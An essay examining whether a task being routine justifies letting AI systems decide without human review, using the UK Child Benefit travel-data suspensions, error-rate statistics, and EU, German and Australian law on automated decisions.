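# Is Task Routineness a Reliable Signal That AI Can Run Unsupervised?

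## What makes a task routine, and what running unsupervised means

Organisations that use AI systems have to decide which work a system may finish on its own and which work a person must review first. Many decide by asking whether the task is routine. They reason that routine work is repetitive and well understood, so a machine can do it alone at little risk while people attend to unusual cases. The rule is older than current AI, and people apply it both to simple scripts that compare two databases and to language models that answer letters. Whether it is a good rule depends on what "routine" means and what people stop doing when a system runs unsupervised.

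One example is stopping a benefit payment because two official records disagree. The UK pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that runs the benefit, began a large-scale check of its claimants against Home Office travel data to find people who seemed to have moved abroad. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes the procedure in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). After some early checks, staff opened an enquiry, suspended the payment at once and sent a letter asking for proof of residence. They opened 23,794 enquiries before HMRC paused at the end of October.

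Each of these was the same small step for the office. HMRC had assessed beforehand that the administrative burden on eligible claimants would be small, but claimants told reporters about suddenly losing income and the stress of trying to prove where they lived. Those who had travelled to other European countries received a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later told a parliamentary committee that HMRC had closed about 23,700 enquiries by late July 2026 and had confirmed that the claimant was eligible in some 14,400 of them. Temporary staff worked through the matches, but this is the sort of task an office would consider handing to an AI system early.

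### Where the idea of a routine task comes from

The usual meaning of "routine" in debates about automation comes from labour economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked why firms that bought computers also hired more college graduates. They reasoned that computers carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly, so they called a task routine if a machine can do it by "following explicit programmed rules". All other tasks were nonroutine, including many that people do every day without effort. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque both counted as nonroutine, because in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for them.

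Industries that had more routine work in 1960, by this definition, adopted computers faster. An industry with a routine share ten percentage points higher ranked an estimated 19 points higher in computer use by 1997. The effect was clear, though routineness accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries.

To measure routineness, Autor and colleagues used ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, for which US Labor Department examiners had scored more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They measured routine mental work by the rating for adapting to set limits, tolerances or standards, and routine manual work by the rating for finger dexterity. They chose three other ratings for nonroutine work. None of the five records what happens when a worker makes a mistake. They had no reason to include that, because they were predicting which work computers would take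 over. A later reader who takes "routine" to mean "safe to leave alone" is adding a claim about safety that the study didn't make.

Autor and colleagues listed "responding to discrepancies" among the problem-solving tasks that computers would leave to people. In the Child Benefit case, finding that a travel record and a benefit claim disagree is routine in their sense, but the suspension of a payment depends on working out what the disagreement means, which is not routine.

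The definition is also a less reliable guide to what machines can do than it used to be. Software that learns from examples now reads handwriting and drives taxis, though nobody wrote out the rules for either task. Office staff who call a task routine today may mean that they could write down the steps, or only that there is a lot of it.

### Four properties in one word

In everyday use, "routine" covers at least four properties of a task: people do it often, they could write down the steps, the cases are much alike, and little is at stake in each case. These properties often occur together, which is probably why one word covers them all, but any one can occur without the other three.

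| Task | Frequent | Steps can be written down | Cases alike | Low stakes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through city traffic, as of 2003 | yes | no | no | no |
| Dividing estates left without a will, in a small law office | no | yes | no | no |
| A rare operation for one particular birth defect | no | no | yes | no |
| Choosing the cover picture for a yearly staff magazine | no | no | no | yes |

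Each property matters for a different reason. Frequency determines how many decisions a system will make and how quickly an organisation could gather evidence about its mistakes. Written steps give a checker something to compare the output with. If cases are alike, good performance on the last thousand is some reason to expect it on the next thousand. Only the stakes bear directly on how serious a mistake would be, and a person can know the other three properties without knowing the stakes.

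Similarity between cases is the hardest to judge from inside an office, because staff see only what is in the records. Some people flew out of Northern Ireland, came back through the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border home. The travel data showed a departure and no return, so in the matched records they looked just like people who had emigrated. Marks reports that HMRC sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and that 744 of them, nine in ten, were eligible. The Northern Ireland enquiries made up under 4% of the total. These travellers were an edge case, meaning a rare case that the usual procedure handles wrongly.

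A routine task is one that people do often, in much the same way, by steps that they could largely write down. Stakes are best left out of this definition. If "routine" also meant that little was at stake, the advice to let machines do routine work alone would be nearly true by definition. It would also help no one, because somebody would have to work out the stakes before knowing whether the task was routine. With stakes left out, the advice is a claim that could be wrong. Stopping a payment on a data mismatch is routine in this sense, and so is checking travellers against a watch list at the border, where a wrong entry can get someone detained.

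### Degrees of supervision

Supervision also comes in degrees. A person may approve every case before the system acts, or the system may act unless someone steps in. It may also act on every case while people review a sample later, or with nobody checking at all.

Engineers had a finer scale long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea equipment, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. A version appears in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard. At the lowest level, the system offers no help. At the next three, it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it acts if the user approves, and at the sixth, it gives the user a limited time to veto before it acts. At the top four levels, the system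 acts first: it tells the user afterwards, tells the user only on request, tells the user only if it decides to, or runs with no human intervention. The standard ties the choice of level to risk and uncertainty, and recommends that automation go no further than suggesting an option when these are greater.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole process. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The Child Benefit exercise shows why this distinction is useful. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office supplied and matched the data, and experienced HMRC staff then chose which matches to act on. They checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job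 in the UK, and dropped 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. HMRC had only temporary staff for the wider rollout. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had been suspended. The National Audit Office concluded that this raised the chance of eligible people losing payments. The front-line task had become simpler and more uniform, and so if anything more routine, but it was more likely to harm the people on the list.

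For AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work using other software, the scale most relevant here is that of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They name five levels after the role left to the user:

- An operator runs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the doing with the agent.
- A consultant gives preferences and direction while the agent leads.
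- An approver comes in only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses these levels to classify agents already on the market. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with a scale for what an organisation authorises an agent to do rather than what the agent could do.

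Feng and colleagues say the approver level suits work with many lower-stakes decisions, so their description includes stakes as well as volume. They concede that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

Their scale needs care in an office setting because its "user" is whoever issued the request, which can be another AI system. An agent at the approver level may therefore have no human approving its actions. The scale also leaves out the person whose benefit or account is at issue, unless that person is the user.

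For the question of harm, a system runs unsupervised when its output takes effect without a person reviewing that case first. Having a person approve every case counts as supervision if the approver really reviews each one. A veto window counts if someone reviews the case before the time runs out. Reviewing samples afterwards leaves every case unsupervised, even those in the sample, because the output has already taken effect, for example by stopping a payment. It is still worth doing, because a random audit, in which people fully check randomly chosen cases, including ones the system was sure about, can reveal how often the system is wrong. HMRC's first rollout is hard to classify because people handled the files, but nobody checked the payroll record, which might have settled the matter, until after the payments were suspended.

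### Errors, reversals and the size of the harm

An adverse decision is one that takes something away from a person or refuses them something. Examples are a denial, a debt, a ban or a stopped payment. The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong. To measure it, an organisation needs the right answer for every case or for a fair sample of cases. Organisations more often have the reversal rate, which is the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that someone overturns. The two rates can be very different. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2,000 wrong. If 1,000 people appeal and 600 of them win, the reversal rate is 60% and the error rate is 2%. The other 1,400 wrong decisions stand, because nobody challenged them or because the appeal failed.

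The monthly figures in the letter from Marks contain a real example of the same trap. By November 2025 HMRC had closed 11,800 of its enquiries, and 92% of those claimants were eligible. By late July 2026, with nearly all enquiries closed, the figure was 61%. In the autumn HMRC had begun to restore some payments automatically using payroll records and to accept confirmation by telephone, which presumably cleared the plainly eligible people first. Treating the November figure as the error rate of the suspensions would have overstated that rate by half. Even the July figure was not quite settled, since the number of people judged ineligible had fallen from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered cases.

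The choice of denominator can matter even more. Those 14,400 eligible claimants are 61% of the closed enquiries but about 0.2% of all families who receive Child Benefit. A manager who looks only at the smaller figure could believe the process hardly ever goes wrong.

The harm an error does also matters, and it depends partly on how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo the error. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a case where errors were hard to undo. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border information platform. A dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old platform in real time, but users of the new one could not amend records themselves and had no dedicated system for reporting mistakes. In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team,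 which could no longer act on them. The ICO found that inaccurate records had led to people being wrongly detained for additional checks. The daily work at the desk may have looked much the same after the change, even though wrong records had become far harder to correct.

As a first approximation, then, the harm to expect from unsupervised errors is

H = n × e × h

where n is the number of decisions that take effect without review, e is the error rate, and h is the average harm of one error, including the time it lasts. This leaves things out, notably whether many errors share one cause and arrive together. But it shows what the word "routine" can contribute. Frequent work means a large n. Written steps and similar cases may well bring e down, and much of the appeal of the rule rests on that. Nothing in the definition of a routine task fixes h.

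The question is whether an organisation can predict, from the fact that a task is routine, how much harm an AI system's unsupervised errors will do. This is narrower than asking whether AI systems are good at routine work, which they often are. The answer would be yes only if the error rate in real caseloads were low enough to make up for the volume, or if a single error in the work that offices call routine reliably did little harm.

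## The case for automating routine tasks first

People who want to start by automating routine tasks compare the machine with the person who would otherwise do the work. They rarely claim that it will make no mistakes. If a tired clerk gets 3% of cases wrong and a machine gets 1% wrong, keeping the clerk on every case triples the errors, so the machine is safer as long as its mistakes are no worse than the clerk's.

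### How well people do repetitive work

The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the effect of monotony in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), a study prompted by wartime worries about radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and responded whenever it made a rare double jump. After the first half-hour they missed clearly more of the jumps. The task took no special skill, and they lapsed because they had almost nothing to respond to. A clerk who spends all day comparing records that nearly always agree is in much the same position, as is one who spends all day approving a machine's routine output. Supporters of the rule therefore doubt that such approval adds much.

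People are also inconsistent when they are wide awake. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an insurance company that had its staff assess identical cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the price of a policy. The typical difference was 55%, and for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, it was 43%. Nobody in the company had noticed how much the result for a customer depended on which employee handled the file.

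The best-known evidence that machines can do better than experts comes from psychology. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared two ways of predicting a person's health or behaviour. In the "clinical" method an expert considers the facts about the person, and in the "mechanical" method a formula or statistical table combines them. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinical method in 6% to 16%. The two performed about equally in the rest, roughly half. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) had earlier reviewed 136 such comparisons and found the mechanical method "almost invariably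 equal to or superior" to the clinical one.

One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same fact the same weight every time. It can outperform people without being complex, and many of the formulas in these studies were very simple. Meta now similarly claims that the AI moderating its platforms makes fewer mistakes than people do.

I would expect the finding to carry over to a good deal of office work, but there are two places where it might not.

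Both reviews concern facts that somebody has already collected. No formula could have cleared the Northern Irish travellers in the Child Benefit case, because neither set of records showed their return, so someone had to ask them. The other difficulty is that a formula always gives the same result for the same inputs, and a language model may not. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for how banks should keep track of AI agents, point out that an agent can take different actions when given identical instructions. An office that wants a formula's consistency from such a system has to test for it.

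### What a clean record can prove

Repetition also produces evidence. Suppose a random audit of 3,000 of a system's decisions finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be large. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

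(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without an error, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. One error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

This argument favours routine work in particular. An office that checks 100 cases a day reaches 3,000 in six working weeks, while a small law office that divides thirty estates a year would need a century.

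The calculation holds for future cases only if they resemble the ones people checked. Even then, it puts an upper limit on the average error rate but reveals very little about the rate in small groups of cases. If one case in 10,000 is of a kind that the system always gets wrong, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The count of checked cases also has to restart with each new version of the software, and Narayanan and Nagaraj note that an outside provider can change the model an agent uses without the bank changing anything.

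The error count also doesn't measure severity. A clean sample of 3,000 could come from a system that makes one error in every 2,000 cases, whether that error misspells a name in a letter or cuts off somebody's only income. The count leaves out errors the checkers couldn't see. An auditor who looked only at the matched travel and benefit records would have passed most of the wrong suspensions in Northern Ireland.

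### Waiting, and where the reviewers go

People can come to harm while they wait for human review. Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality of about 40,000 people, was the first in the country to introduce fully automated decisions in its social services, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare*. In the municipality's own account, which the OECD published in a collection of public-sector innovations, the time to handle a social assistance case (support for people with too little to live on) fell from 10 days to 1. Waiting nine more days is a serious harm for someone who can't pay for food, and a study that counted only wrong decisions would not include it.

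The procedure is simple. UiPath, which supplies the software, describes a robot that runs each morning before staff arrive and collects the online applications from the previous 24 hours. According to the Eticas Foundation, the system checks them against other records, such as those of the tax agency. It then gives staff a report on who received a payment and who didn't, and they can handle exceptions or overrule a decision.

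"Fully automated" probably describes only some of the cases. A chart in slides by Schlyter (2018), who managed the unit, seems to show that the software handled the decision and payment in 26% to 37% of cases each month, and the calculation in far more. The arrangement was also legally doubtful. AlgorithmWatch reported that Trelleborg and its lawyers were alone in thinking that a municipality could delegate such decisions to a machine. Neither point changes the gain in speed, but the municipality supplied the speed figures, and they don't include how many of the faster decisions were wrong.

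Supporters of the rule also argue that reviewing every case can leave staff too little time to review any of them properly. Suppose reviewers have a total of 100 hours a week for 10,000 cases. That gives them an average of 36 seconds per case, which is enough time to approve a case but not to examine it. If AI handles 9,000 routine cases alone, the reviewers can spend six minutes on each of the other 1,000.

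Trelleborg promised to put "more time and resources to the work that matters", by which it meant helping individual people into work. Schlyter's slides show 450 people leaving social assistance for a job or studies in 2017, up from 369 in 2016. That fits the promise, although many other things affect how many people find work in a given year. The Eticas Foundation reports that the number of caseworkers fell from 11 to 3. Some of the eight may have moved to job counselling, but the rule of automating routine tasks first doesn't prevent a manager from using the saved time to cut wage costs, which would leave the difficult cases with no more attention than before.

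### A "narrow procedural task" in European law

The European Union has written a version of the rule into its AI Act. The Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including hiring, public benefits, policing and migration, and treats systems intended for those uses as high-risk by default. High-risk systems must have human oversight, among other requirements. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm if it meets one of four conditions. The first is that the system performs "a narrow procedural task". The other three cover systems that improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment.

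The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of narrow procedural tasks. A system may sort school applications by the grade applied for, or flag incomplete forms so that an office can return them. It may also scan visa files, put passports and itineraries into fixed folders, and mark exact duplicates. Once a system scores or ranks the material, or labels a document as more or less useful, the Commission no longer regards the task as narrow and procedural.

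This is a real instance of the rule because the type of task stands in for the risk. Under the draft, a provider whose system meets one of the four conditions does not have to assess separately how much harm it could do. The provider also decides for itself whether the system meets a condition. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and always together with the requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system that refused benefit claims by one simple written rule would be doing routine work but would still be high-risk. The Act therefore gives good support to automating routine paperwork but very little to automating routine decisions.

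Even routine paperwork is not perfectly safe to automate. Checking that a form is complete is a clerical step, but if a system wrongly flags a complete form as incomplete, the applicant has to send it again and wait.

The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or movements. An AI system that inferred from travel records that a parent had emigrated would very probably count as profiling, so an EU provider could not exempt it, however simple the comparison was. The provider also could not avoid the rule by splitting the work among several small components, because the Commission treats linked components, including groups of AI agents, as one system if their joint output influences a decision about an individual.

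Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but kept the exemption. The law firm Osborne Clarke's updated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still has all four conditions and the exception for profiling. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplifies the registration of exempt systems, but providers must still register them and, before putting them on the market, document why they consider them exempt. The high-risk rules for the eight areas apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so there is no record yet of how well the exemption separates safe systems from harmful ones.

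### Agents with unreviewed routine actions

Proposals for governing AI agents use the word "routine" more directly. Narayanan and Nagaraj rate an agent's autonomy from 1 to 5. At level 3, a person reads the logs every day. At level 4, the agent passes exceptions to a person instead of deciding them itself, and nobody reviews its routine actions. At level 5, nobody reviews any individual actions.

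Because routine actions can still do harm, Narayanan and Nagaraj add a separate score, from 1 to 10, for the worst harm a wrong output could do. The head of the business line sets the score and the chief risk officer countersigns it. An agent that writes directly into a credit-decision system without human confirmation scores 10, even if its decisions are all alike. They have tested the scheme only in a simulation with 17 agents. The simulation shows that a failure in one agent blocks the agents that depend on it, as intended, but it doesn't show whether level 4 is safe for real customers.

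Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, link autonomy to task complexity instead. They measure how well agents perform as tasks get more complex, and offer the result as guidance on how much independence to give an agent in a particular kind of work. This approach is close to the routine-first rule, since it favors delegating simple tasks, and it does not take stakes into account.

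Their survey of 43 benchmarks, the standard tests for agents, shows that the public evidence is patchy. Management work is 88% digital by their estimate but supplies only 1.4% of the test examples, and legal work is 70% digital but supplies 0.3%. Test designers seem to prefer tasks whose results are easy to verify. An office that wants to know how an agent handles its own routine correspondence will mostly have to find out for itself, and a large caseload and a random audit help it do so.

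### Two systems that have worked for decades

Mail sorting is probably the best example in favour of automating routine tasks first. A camera photographs the envelope, software reads the address, and a printed barcode guides the letter through the later machines. Nobody approves each reading. When the software can't read an address, it sends the picture to an operator, who types the address in. In the late 1990s the US Postal Service ran 55 centres for this work, and it has since closed nearly all of them because the software improved. Much of that improvement was in reading handwriting, which Autor and colleagues gave as an example of nonroutine work.

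The post office had an unusual advantage because the parts of an address can be used to check each other. The postcode, town and street have to match each other and a list of places that receive mail, so a misreading often produces an address that doesn't exist. If a misreading gets through, a postal worker or the person who receives the letter can usually spot it, and the usual result is a few days' delay.

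Email providers have filtered spam without human review since around the turn of the century, at volumes that no staff could read. Google reported in 2015 that less than 0.05% of wanted mail in its Gmail service went to the spam folder. Messages stay in that folder for some weeks, and the user can move one back with a single click, which also reports the error to the provider. The filters have kept working even though spammers constantly change their methods, because millions of users supply corrections within hours. So work that changes a great deal can still be suitable for a machine if the feedback is fast enough.

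Spam filters can make errors that users have no way to notice. Providers reject some messages before they reach any folder, and a person who never sees a job offer can't report it missing. People tolerate this mainly because senders of important messages have other ways to reach them.

### What supporters of the rule have to show

Benefits and insurance claims lack some of these advantages, so anyone who extends the rule to them must also show that hard cases are few or that the system can recognise and escalate them. A system can often detect a misread address because it matches no real one, but nothing in the records identified the Northern Irish travellers as hard cases.

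The work must also remain similar to the work people checked, unless corrections arrive as quickly as they do in an inbox. If the work changes too much, the clean record comes from cases the office no longer gets.

Finally, the remaining errors have to do little harm in total. A system that decides a million cases a year could make close to a thousand mistakes annually even if a check of 3,000 cases found none. In mail sorting, that would mean a thousand late letters. If each mistake stopped a family's income, the office would need a much stronger justification than a low error rate.

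## The case for judging tasks by harm, and the case for a human decision

On the harm-based view, the more an AI system's mistakes could hurt people, the stronger the justification it needs to run unsupervised. An organisation that accepts this could assess potential harm first and consider routineness later, if at all. Supporters of the human-decision view go further in some cases, because they think a person should make certain decisions even if an AI would make fewer mistakes.

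### Risk as likelihood and consequence

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who analysed the safety of nuclear plants, defined risk by three questions in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981): what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Knowing that a task is routine helps in estimating how likely a failure is, but not how much harm it would do.

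Recording deaths is highly routine office work. The US Social Security Administration receives roughly three million death reports a year, and in 2025 it said that less than a third of 1% of them were wrong. That rate could still mean almost 10,000 errors a year. A living person recorded as dead can lose their benefits and, once their bank learns of the record, the use of their account.

The best argument for judging tasks by harm is that harm is what people want to avoid, and routineness is at most a proxy for it. An organisation that has to check the consequences anyway, in case the proxy is wrong, gains little by starting with routineness.

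*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) considers what AI can do in a job separately from the consequences if it fails. Gao and Huang had four language models rate 2,087 work activities from a US occupational database on two scales. The first, from 0 to 3, rated whether an AI agent could do the activity unaided. The second, from 1 to 5, rated the consequences of failure, where 1 meant minor inefficiency, 4 meant severe litigation risk, and 5 meant injury or death. A risk rating of 4 caps an activity's automation score at 0.3, however capable the AI is, and a rating of 5 sets it to zero. For comparison, data scientists score about 0.70 as an occupation.

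Gao and Huang chose the cap and the veto themselves, so their results can't show that risky work ought to stay with people. Their evidence on how well anyone can rate risk is more useful. They had 31 experts rate 100 of the activities. Experts and models agreed closely on feasibility, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical order). On consequences, the correlation was only 0.57 for the technologists and 0.53 for the experts in law, ethics and management.

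This disagreement is the main objection to the harm-based view. People can see whether a task is repetitive, but they have to estimate its consequences, and their estimates differ. They may also disagree about whose harm counts. Gao and Huang's scale mostly describes trouble for a business, so a parent's loss of a month of benefit might rate very low on it if the parent doesn't sue.

Supporters can reply that the hard judgments are mostly in the middle of the scale. When the four models agreed about an activity's risk, the experts' average ratings were also close to theirs. People can tell without a panel that stopping an income is worse than sending a duplicate letter. In its *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026), People with Disability Australia bases a limit on this kind of clear harm. It wants the government to rule out automation where a decision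 would remove income or support that is essential to someone's health and wellbeing.

The Child Benefit checks give some support to both sides. HMRC considered the effect on eligible families beforehand, but assessed it poorly, partly because it asked about paperwork when the worse harm was lost income.

Kaplan and Garrick also warned against simply multiplying likelihood by consequence. If an eviction counts as 10,000 times as bad as a late letter, one eviction in a million cases has the same product as one late letter in a hundred, but most people would not regard the two as interchangeable. A veto like Gao and Huang's is one way to avoid treating them as equivalent. However, it ignores likelihood altogether and would keep people in charge of dangerous work even where they do it worse than a machine.

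### Decisions that may need a person

A harm-based test without a veto would let a machine decide anything if its errors were rare or mild enough. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, argues for stricter limits. He grants that automation can make decisions faster, more consistent and often more accurate, but he still wants people involved, at least in some areas, for reasons that have little to do with average accuracy.

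One reason for a human decision is that legislatures can't foresee every case, so they often give officials discretion and expect them to use it. English courts require an official to consider each person's circumstances and be prepared to depart from policy. An official who follows a policy blindly "fetters" that discretion and acts unlawfully. A system that applies the same fixed criteria to everyone could therefore be unlawful even if most of its results were sensible.

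Sales also argues from what the state owes the person affected. In a 1993 case about life prisoners, the UK's highest court held that a Home Secretary who sets a minimum term must show "how his mind is working". A learning algorithm may be unable to give a comparable explanation. A hearing can bring out facts that the file lacks, and it gives the person the experience of being heard by another human being. Sales thinks that predictions from past behaviour can be disrespectful in themselves, because they don't account for people's capacity to change.

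When Parliament gives a decision to a particular official, that official normally can't hand it to someone else and avoid responsibility for the result. Permission to delegate the decision to a junior colleague may not cover delegating it to software.

Some of these arguments could weaken with time. Parliament can authorise automated decisions, and Sales says only that AI is badly suited to evaluative judgments "at the moment". He also notes that English law has no general duty to give reasons and that a well-built system can leave a better audit trail than a person does. The point about discretion seems to me the most durable. Where the law leaves a real choice open, there may be no correct answer to measure a machine's accuracy against. Reproducing officials' past decisions would show only that a system was consistent with them.

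The main objection to requiring a human decision is that it can seriously harm other people. If a machine would wrongly refuse fewer applicants than the clerks do, keeping the clerks leaves more people without money they are legally owed, in order to preserve a hearing that many would never have requested. The human may also add little. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, an article that defends legal limits on automation, concedes that an overseer may lack the technical knowledge or the time to review a decision properly.

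A defender of human decisions can answer much of this by treating approvals and refusals differently. The machine could approve clear cases and send every proposed refusal to a person. Most applicants would get their money quickly, and those about to lose something could explain themselves first. Their explanations would also prevent errors when they include facts that aren't in any record, as they would have for the Northern Irish travellers. The arrangement fails if the reviewer merely agrees with the machine, and it doesn't catch wrong approvals.

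The two views can also disagree when little is at stake. A public library's rules might let staff waive a £2 fine if the borrower has a good reason. A supporter of the harm-based view would let a machine decide, but someone who thinks every discretionary choice needs a person would not. This suggests that discretion alone is too broad a test.

### Significant decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, combines the two views. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. As in the harm-based view, this right depends on the decision's effects, regardless of whether the task is routine. The usual remedy is to involve a person in the decision.

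In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide who makes an automated decision when two companies are involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

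According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. So a company can't avoid Article 22 just by leaving the refusal to someone else.

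The CJEU also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. But the exceptions are wide. An organisation may automate a significant decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, such a law may cover the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. The safeguards include the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, but people may be able to use them only after the decision has taken effect. A company or agency can therefore comply with Article 22 and still run a system unsupervised.

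The article may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider reform in October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

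Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build the high-risk systems described earlier so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. The oversight has to match the system's risk and autonomy, so the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

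### Germany's test of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, by contrast, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion means a choice between lawful outcomes. A margin of judgment means leeway in deciding whether someone meets a condition, as when an examiner marks an essay.

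Of all these laws, section 35a comes closest to the idea of automating routine tasks first, because a decision without discretion is one for which the legislature has largely written down the steps. It also has the same weakness, because it doesn't mention stakes. German law requires the authorities to withdraw the licence of a driver who reaches eight penalty points. Since they have no discretion, the test wouldn't prevent automating the withdrawal, even though it could end a lorry driver's career. The requirement for a separate legal provision at least gives lawmakers an occasion to consider such consequences.

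Under the Act, an authority that issues decisions automatically may also skip the usual hearing and, in some circumstances, the written reasons. It must still consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automatic process would have missed. A traveller who had come home by an unrecorded route could benefit from that rule, but only if the explanation reached the office in time.

A separate German code governs social benefits, and it does not ban automating discretionary decisions. An authority may fully automate a benefits decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A person or a system must therefore determine which cases give such a reason.

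### Australia's proposals

Australia has no general law on automated decisions in government. A royal commission recommended one in 2023, after the unlawful automated debt scheme known as Robodebt. The government's legislative drafters work from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The *Note* says that an agency needs express authority in legislation before a computer can make an administrative decision under that legislation, and that the agency should take legal advice before automating anything that involves judgment. Its examples of judgment include deciding whether someone has made reasonable efforts and, more surprisingly, whether to begin an investigation. HMRC's staff opened thousands of enquiries as a routine first step, so an office can easily treat a decision as clerical when a lawyer would call it a judgment.

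The guidance also requires the law to name a person who is ultimately responsible, usually a minister or the head of an agency. The law then treats the computer's decision as that person's own, so it is clear whom to sue. But this is much less than Sales has in mind, because the head of a large agency will not have looked at the case and may be unable to explain the decision.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. The policy paper behind it, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), proposes safeguards that increase with the risk. For high-risk uses, such as cancelling a welfare payment, a person would have to check the decision and could override it. Chaney wants the rules to cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI, because most automated decisions in government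 don't involve AI. This fits the harm-based view, since losing a payment harms a family just as much when the software is simple.

The bill also reflects the human-decision view. It would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page from a parliament-tracking service. The summary also lists a public register of systems and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The bill was still before parliament in September, and as a private member's bill it would need votes from well beyond Chaney's side.

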